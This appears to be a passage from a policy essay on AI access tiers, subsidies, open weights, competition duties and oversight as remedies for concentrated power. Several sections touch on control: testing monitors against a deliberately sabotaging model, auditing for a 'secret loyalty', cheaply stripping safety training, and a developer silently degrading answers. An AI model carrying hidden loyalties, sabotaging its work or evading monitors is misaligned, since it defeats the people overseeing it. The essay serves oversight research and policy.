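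Google would be checking itself, because it runs its own models in its own cloud. Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers would be hard to tax, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem.

The tax might also raise less than an allowance would cost. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to make other products, so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. That exemption would cover much of the market, including a large part of Anthropic's sales. If ChatGPT's 100 million paying subscribers all paid $20 a month, a 10 percent tax would raise $2.4 billion a year worldwide. That would not cover even the Sol allowance for 10 million people, and many countries would share the money.

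The tax also works against its purpose if companies pass it on to customers. A $20 plan would become a $22 plan, and some people who can barely afford it now would cancel. A levy on developers' revenue has the same weakness, although developers facing strong competition might absorb part of the cost.

### The comparison with rural electricity

Frazier and Axios both compare unequal access to AI with unequal access to electricity. By 1930, nearly 90 percent of American urban homes had electricity but only about 10 percent of farms did. Private utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered farms. The Rural Electrification Administration, a New Deal agency, closed the gap through years of federal loans. The case shows that a government can bring a useful technology to people the market has left out for decades.

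Loans suited rural electrification better than they would suit AI tokens. A power line is a large one-off expense, but it lasts for decades, so customers can repay the loan through their bills. If a line costs $1,000 per farm and lasts 25 years, each farm's share comes to $40 a year before interest. Tokens are used up, so the government would have to pay for a token allowance again every month.

The gap also has a different cause. Utilities did not serve most farms, while AI companies already serve most people who have a connection and can pay. Farmers who got electricity got the same electricity as people in cities, but someone with a public allowance for Luna would still have a weaker model than a neighbour who pays for Astra, and would face a new gap with each release.

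Broadband is a closer comparison, and its record is worse. The US government spent tens of billions of dollars, mostly on subsidies to rural telephone companies, but about 30 million rural Americans still lacked high-speed access, according to Brookings' *Striking a deal to strengthen broadband access for all*. Under Frazier's plan, people would choose where to spend the money, so companies would have to attract users to get it.

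Governments can also withdraw subsidies, including those for the internet access people need to use a token allowance. The US telecommunications regulator ended E-Rate support for Wi-Fi on school buses and for hotspots that schools and libraries lent to pupils. New America reports that the federal government has halted or cut other funds for closing the internet divide while promoting AI.

### National plans and public computing

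A government can also buy one company's plan for a whole group of people. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI announced an agreement with Estonia to bring ChatGPT Edu, its plan for schools and universities, to the country's secondary schools. Such deals narrow the gap in quality between free and paid users, and a flat price makes the budget predictable. But the government may pay for accounts that nobody opens. If it pays $5 a month per person and only one person in five uses the plan, it pays $25 a month per active user. Schools may also have built their lessons around the product by the time the contract ends, so the supplier can ask for a higher price.

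A developer can cover the cost of access, as OpenAI does for academics. Taxpayers pay nothing, but the developer decides who qualifies and how long the offer lasts.

With public computing, a government buys or rents chips and gives people time on them. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot for researchers, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024. Public chips let universities and small firms train their own models or run open-weight ones at a larger scale. Users can't run Astra or Fable on these chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights. The chips also lose value as better ones appear, and a committee has to decide who gets time on them, which adds another approval step.

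### Duties on companies that sell AI

Subsidies don't protect a company whose supplier refuses to serve it. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding-tool start-up Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up. According to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), Anthropic executives said they did not want to help OpenAI. Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code.

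Ramzanali and Rajan want a law to stop AI developers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or quality. It would also stop developers from favouring their own applications or companies they have a stake in. OpenAI's investment fund, for instance, has put money into Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers and competes with other OpenAI customers.

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point out in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that lawmakers once placed similar duties on railways, telegraph companies and telephone companies. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already bans some large platforms from favouring their own products, but the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

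One objection is that rivalry between developers makes such a law unnecessary, because no developer stays ahead for long. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even a temporary lead can do lasting harm to companies that depend on the leading model. This is plausible for a start-up with a few months of cash, but less so for a large customer that can switch developers.

Besanson, who formally modeled when a supplier gains by giving competitors worse service, proposes four duties. They would apply to a supplier only if its customers depend heavily on its AI, it competes with them in several markets, switching is costly, and a regulator has measured discrimination.

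| Duty | What the supplier must do | What a regulator would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal service quality | Serve competitors about as well as its own products | Response times, error rates and usage limits in its own app and through the API |
| Open routing | When an assistant picks a tool for the user, record the options, the choice and any commercial ties | How often the assistant picks the supplier's tool when another is better |
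| Non-discriminatory terms | Offer similar customers similar terms, even if they compete with it or also use its rivals | Prices and contract conditions |
| Transparency about restricted tiers | Publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable need and set conditions for wider release | Test scores of restricted and public models, and the list of approved customers |

Suppliers could still give discounts for large contracts and act against abuse. Small differences in quality would also be allowed, partly because the tests are noisy and a strict rule might discourage investment. Besanson suggests tolerating a gap of 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from zero to one, but treats a gap above 0.1 as a sign that a supplier needs regulating. A supplier with a gap of 0.12 might therefore come under the rules and already comply with them.

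Regulators would need real measurements before applying any of this. Besanson says Google meets all four conditions, but the paper's own values for Google imply a service gap too small to qualify.

The duty on restricted tiers has a similar problem. A restriction counts as discrimination if the tier gap multiplied by the share of customers shut out exceeds 0.2, unless the supplier is open enough about it. Nearly all of Anthropic's customers lack access to Claude Mythos 5.2, so the result depends almost entirely on the tier gap. On a test of scientific research, Mythos barely outscores the public Fable 5.2, so the gap is about 0.01 and Anthropic would be far below the threshold. On hacking tasks where safeguards prevent Fable from making any progress, the gap would be 1, putting Anthropic far above it.

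Besanson judged in April that Project Glasswing already met the conditions for a legitimate safety restriction, partly because Anthropic had admitted its competitors Google and Microsoft. But if a supplier must admit everyone with a comparable need, Glasswing fell far short, because even after its June expansion it had reached only a tiny fraction of those Anthropic thought would need such tools.

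Courts would also have to decide which reasons for refusing a customer are legitimate. A developer would clearly be justified in refusing a criminal group. Windsurf is a harder case, because if OpenAI had bought it, OpenAI might have used Claude's answers to train its own models. An exception for developers who fear copying would protect them from a real danger, but they could use it against almost any competitor.

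These duties would mainly narrow the gap in quality between a developer's applications and its competitors'. Suppliers would bear most of the cost and might pass it on. A freelancer who can't afford Astra would gain only indirectly, if more competition brought prices down. A supplier could also comply without helping anyone, by making its own application slower.

### Fairer approval

Some models are available only to approved applicants, so widening access to them depends on the approval process. A fair programme would publish its criteria, decide by a deadline, give reasons for a refusal and let applicants appeal to somebody outside the company. Anthropic publishes criteria and aims for deadlines at two of its three levels, but offers no independent appeal. Adding one would cost far less than subsidising tokens, and developers could share one appeals body.

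An appeal against a refusal of access helps only if it is quick. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by six to seven months in computer security, so a defender who wins an appeal after three months has lost about half the time before attackers can get a similar model. The appeals body would also need to see the evidence behind the refusal, and that evidence may be secret if it comes from a government. Published access criteria can still shut out small firms if meeting them requires expensive security measures.

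### Using a model and studying it

Safety researchers and auditors outside the AI companies need two kinds of access. Some want to use a model for tasks such as writing code or checking an argument, and they need the best model, plenty of tokens and safeguards that don't block their work. Others want to study the model itself and may need to retrain it, examine its internal calculations, write the first words of its answer to see how it continues, or test it without safeguards.

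A researcher who wants to know whether a monitoring system would catch an AI that sabotages its own work may first have to train a model to commit sabotage. A $500 ChatGPT subscription provides more than enough tokens for most people who only want to use the model, but it doesn't allow this kind of training.

An organisation can have access to a model for testing without having access for its other research. A reader commenting on *Model access for third-parties* noted that METR had said it received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards to test before the model's release. That doesn't mean METR's staff could use the model for their other research. According to another comment, a code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers to give evaluators versions with minimal safeguards, but only for evaluation.

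In mid-2026, security professionals could apply for looser safeguards, but one reader knew of no similar programme for AI researchers. Apollo Research, which tests models, reportedly could use Fable only with its strict safeguards on AI research in place.

Outsiders may also have reasons not to complain. They depend on developers' goodwill, and they may want to keep their own access quiet. One reader thought evaluators had a good reason to keep special access secret, since other organisations would otherwise badger the developer for the same. Another objected that safety organisations should not make developers' arguments for them. If developers had to publish who qualifies for each kind of access, evaluators would no longer have a privately granted favour to protect.

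Letting outsiders retrain a model could leak trade secrets or help someone misuse it. A reader who favours access argued that the extra risk would be small if there were few outsiders, perhaps one for every five employees who already have that access. Developers also have to guard against disloyal employees, and the same protections would make it easier to admit outsiders. But equal access would be worth much less if it covered only released models, because the developer's staff would still be working with stronger ones.

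### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can use that model without the developer's approval. The developer can't reject individual applicants, cut off a user or give a competitor slower service. Researchers can retrain the model and look inside it, but they usually can't see how the developer made it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* explains that open-weight developers publish the weights but not the methods that produced them.

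Some developers also attach conditions. Ramzanali and Rajan note that heavy users of Meta's Llama models have to sign a licence, which Meta could in theory use to treat customers differently.

Large models are expensive to run even when their weights are open. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each is compressed to half a byte, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes. Holding them takes at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost $450,000 at $25,000 per processor. Many users can share these machines, so most people would buy tokens from a company that runs the model for them. Irwin and colleagues point out that many poorer countries have to rent advanced chips from richer ones. A ministry in one of these countries may be free to use the model but still depend on a foreign cloud company to run it.

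Customers also don't move to open models in large numbers just because they are cheaper. Research cited by Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) found that closed models had about 80 percent of use and 96 percent of revenue, so customers paid about six times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones. Brookings attributes this to the cost of switching. Customers may also think closed models are better, and recent evidence suggests that closed models are often several months ahead.

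Developers pay to train open-weight models and may stop publishing them if they can't earn the money back. Governments could pay developers to publish, or could train open models themselves. Poor users would still need help with the cost of running the models. An allowance could cover this if the certified suppliers included companies that host open-weight models.

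## Whether access policy is a good lever against concentrated power

Wider access costs money and can make dangerous models easier to misuse, so it has to reduce concentrated power by enough to be worth both. The argument that it would do so needs four premises:

1. Exclusive access to the strongest AI is a main route to power that nobody can check.
2. Wider access gives other people the means to resist that power.
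3. The extra misuse is tolerable.
4. Somebody can enforce the rules on access without becoming a new gatekeeper.

Each premise is more plausible for some kinds of access than for others. A cheaper subscription for the public, a hospital's use of a restricted hacking model and an auditor's tests of an unreleased model all widen access, but they have little else in common.

### Models that nobody sells

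Forethought expects companies to keep their most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons research, off the market for safety reasons. If so, price tiers are the wrong target, because even if a government bought every citizen a $200 plan, a chief executive who planned to seize power with an unreleased model would have the same advantage.

But access policy can also cover models that are not for sale. Forethought wants developers to share dangerous capabilities with auditors, government AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, and wants several parties to monitor how everyone uses them. The first premise is therefore a far stronger argument for giving access to institutions that can check a developer than for making subscriptions cheaper. Cheaper plans could still matter for political influence, because a rich group's advantage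 there often comes from how much AI it can buy.

Access policy of any kind does little against a model with a secret loyalty to one person. If everybody uses the same compromised model, it could give bad advice to that person's opponents, and wider access would only mean that more people receive it.

### Whether access lets people resist

An auditor with the same model as the developer would still have far fewer chips to run it on. Forethought thinks that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a highly advanced system, and that senior managers could direct more computing power to their own projects.

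How much this matters depends on whether the two sides are doing the same work. Suppose a chief executive has secretly altered 100 of a company's 100,000 program files, and an auditor can afford to examine 3,000 files at random, using a model that recognises every altered file it examines. Each altered file has a 3 percent chance of being sampled, so the chance that the auditor misses all 100 is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. With a weaker model that recognises only one altered file in ten, that chance rises to about 74 percent, and the auditor would have to examine 30,000 files to bring it back to 5 percent.

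A better model can make up for a small budget when the job is to check someone else's work. It can't if the chief executive needs to alter only one file, because the auditor would probably never look at that file. It also doesn't help much in contests decided by volume, such as flooding a court with filings.

A model's owner also keeps control over the answers that API customers get. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a policy that let Anthropic make some answers worse, without telling users, when they seemed to be using its model to train competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. An owner could secretly give worse answers to a journalist or regulator who was investigating it.

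Howard (2023) makes a broader version of this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. People with full access to a model can retrain it and study its parameters, which gives them far more power than people who can only use a restricted service have. Rules that confine everyone else to the service would protect that advantage and give power-hungry people a reason to steal the model or take over the company that owns it.

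Howard and Konwinski therefore want more openness. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a private company. It would need frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models, but Konwinski accepts that it would not match the largest companies' budgets. Scientists there could investigate a developer without its permission, though perhaps with weaker models than the developer's own. A cheaper precaution is to investigate one company with a competitor's model, which works as long as several companies have models of similar strength.

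The remaining objection is that broad sales finance the companies people fear. At the 50 percent margin in the earlier example, a public Astra allowance for 10 million people would leave OpenAI with $7.2 billion a year above the cost of running the model. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions, so taxpayers might also be paying to train the next model that OpenAI keeps for its staff.

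A government could reduce this effect by letting people spend the allowance on open-weight models. Sales also give companies a reason to release their models. Forethought expects a single national AI project to share less than competing companies, because it would have no market share to lose. The objection is a good reason to be careful with subsidies, but it hardly applies to access for auditors, which brings a developer little or no revenue.

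### Arming attackers

Wider access also helps people who want to do harm. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), most stages of a cyberattack used to require skilled people, who were scarce and took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. If AI does this work, attackers can target many more organisations, including poorly defended ones that few skilled people would have spent time on.

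Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that access should narrow as capability grows. They propose three tiers:

- Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could use them anonymously.
- Models for research and development would require registration, with identity checks and records of use for the stronger ones.
- Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could download the weights.

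A public body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would decide the tier, so a modest model that controls part of a power grid would be in the same tier as a frontier model.

Opponents of open weights at the frontier argue mainly that a developer can't undo the release. They cite research in which removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B took less than $200 of computing power. Testing the published version therefore reveals little about the versions other people make from it.

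The proposal deals with misuse much better than with concentrated power. Its mathematical form is X ≤ B, where X is the breadth of access to a system, from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous downloads, and B is a limit that falls as the system becomes more dangerous. This sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that shares its model with nobody complies, although that is the situation Forethought fears most. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. They call for access for auditors and independent testers in the upper two tiers, but their formula doesn't require it. To address concentrated power as well, the formula would also need to set a minimum level of access.

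*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, recommends almost the opposite. It says governments should permit powerful open models unless they have confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. The commentary accepts that open models are easier to misuse, but points out that others besides developers can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, for example, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. It warns that the alternative is "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential AI from a few companies.

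The August 2025 commentary sets a reasonable standard of evidence, but its claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is out of date. It stopped being true for hacking eight months later, with Claude Mythos Preview.

The third premise is therefore true of some capabilities and false of others. Forethought recommends normally sharing strategic planning capabilities widely, because many people can use them to protect their interests. It recommends sharing AI research capabilities with employees and auditors, so that nobody can build secret loyalties too sophisticated for others to detect. For military capabilities, it recommends oversight by several government bodies rather than wide access.

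### The new gatekeeper

Someone has to decide who counts as a defender, an auditor or a vetted organisation. The US government began to take on this role in 2026. Under the June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can choose to give the government a covered frontier model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to work with officials to select those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

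Ten days later, the government used export controls against Anthropic's new models. Citing CNBC, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the government was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House still described participation as voluntary. It reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it.

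Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that, under secret rules, officials could, for example, treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee the same status. The Center is a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration, but more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A month later, Democrats were still pressing for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

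Secrecy can also favour large companies. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for a later administration, however good the original intentions. Howard similarly predicted in 2023 that a board licensing frontier AI might become the most powerful group in the world.

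The danger comes mainly from officials' discretion, which a law can limit. A law requiring developers to give auditors and both parties' representatives access on the same day would leave officials little to decide. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants any restriction to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule it. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) similarly calls for AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable.

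According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in a statute. But when companies comply with informal requests, there may be no order for a court to review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The US approach in 2026 is therefore evidence against the fourth premise. If a legislature passed a law with published criteria, it might work better.

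### Defenders and overseers first

One policy between open release and tight restriction is to give access first to people who protect others. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls this "differential access". It aims to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three levels of access. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and monitoring, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few defenders. Those defenders would need access to prepare for attackers who might steal a model, build their own or wait for an open-weight one.

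The policy is well suited to AI that can find software flaws, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. Suppose a model finds 10,000 serious flaws, and attackers get an equally good model eight months later. Ee and Kraprayoon think open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly that long. The table below shows how many flaws remain by then.

| Repairs per month | Head start | Flaws left |
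|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 months | 6,000 |
| 500 | 12 months | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 8 months | 2,000 |

Doubling the speed of repairs does more here than extending the restriction by four months. It also avoids some of the drawbacks of a longer restriction. Ee and Kraprayoon list three: useful products reach the market later, outsiders can't check developers' claims, and the gap between people with and without AI widens.

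They therefore want governments to do more than hand out access. Officials would identify the organisations whose failure would do the most damage, pay for tools that suit a water company or a hospital, and send engineers to install them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also concludes that trusted access needs to come with fast prioritising and repair.

Developers' own access programmes leave gaps. Government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved in them than large technology firms are, according to *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by the policy institute IAPS. IAPS adds that developers lack the government's secret intelligence about threats. The June order tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including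 frontier models where appropriate.

Early access helps defenders much less when the AI's ability is designing dangerous viruses. A laboratory that gets access first may learn about new threats, but it can't protect everyone against them in advance, and a vaccine against one virus may not work against the next. Each additional laboratory with access also adds to the risk that the ability will leak. Defenders would gain more from other tools, such as software that recognises suspicious orders at companies that make DNA. Howard suggests using AI to find equipment that needs better protection, such as benchtop DNA printers. A few specialists could do that even if most hospitals and laboratories didn't have the model.

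For a capability like this, the main reason to share access is to let outsiders check how the developer uses it. A few overseeing institutions may be enough if, for example, each has a 50 percent chance of noticing and stopping an abuse by the developer and a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the capability.

| Institutions with access | Chance that all miss the abuse | Chance of a leak within a year |
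|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 2% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 18% |

With these made-up numbers, the first five institutions provide nearly all the protection, and the next fifteen mostly add risk. The calculation assumes that the institutions act independently. Five agencies that answer to the same president might all ignore the same abuse, in which case they protect the public no better than one. For information too sensitive to publish, Forethought recommends a more varied group, with company employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent experts.

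Project Glasswing gave defenders access first, but most of its launch partners were technology companies with no authority over Anthropic. They could repair flaws that an attacker might have used, including an attacker inside an AI developer, but could not inspect how Anthropic's managers were using the model.

### Comparison with other remedies

Governments have other ways to prevent concentrated power. The table below compares them with wider access by showing which step each would make false in the argument that price tiers concentrate power. It omits the sixth step, the claim that widening access is worth its cost.

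| Remedy | Step it would break | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised access | 1. Some people have stronger AI | Models that nobody sells |
| Open weights | 2. The gap lasts long enough to matter | The wait before publication, and unequal computing power |
| Early access for defenders | 3. Users of the stronger AI gain from it | Dangers that defenders can't repair in advance |
| Competition law | 4. The gains persist | Abuse of power by a head of state |
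| Oversight of internal use | 5. Nobody can check the resulting power | Abuses that overseers fail to recognise |
| Divided control inside companies | 5. Nobody can check the resulting power | Managers who conspire, or a government that takes over |

Using the earlier figure of 80 percent for each step, the chance that the first five are all true is about 33 percent. A remedy that halves the chance of any one step halves this to about 16 percent. But remedies at the fifth step also work against power that did not come from tiers, such as a chief executive's private use of an unreleased model.

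Oversight of AI companies' internal use of their models was still mostly voluntary in autumn 2026. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment with the White House that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitment leaves the companies regulating themselves. Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory and to require more examination of models before companies use them internally. Those rules would apply to models used only inside the companies, which people couldn't access with a token allowance.

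Companies can also make it harder for one person to misuse a model. Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve access to a version without safeguards, and dividing development among separate teams. A company could record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places, so that staff could detect later tampering. An independent board could oversee these measures. They may slow the company's work, and a determined chief executive could try to remove them, though that would be harder if a law or government contract required them.

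Competition law could stop the leading developers from merging or shutting out rivals, which would help keep several companies at the frontier. Regulators and armies could then use one company's models to check another's. But Forethought expects competition to push companies and armies to automate quickly, which would leave fewer people in a position to refuse an unlawful order.

Oversight of AI developers and overseers' access to capable models depend on each other. To find a secret loyalty in a developer's AI, auditors need both a model good enough to recognise it and a legal right to see the developer's code, training data and records of use.
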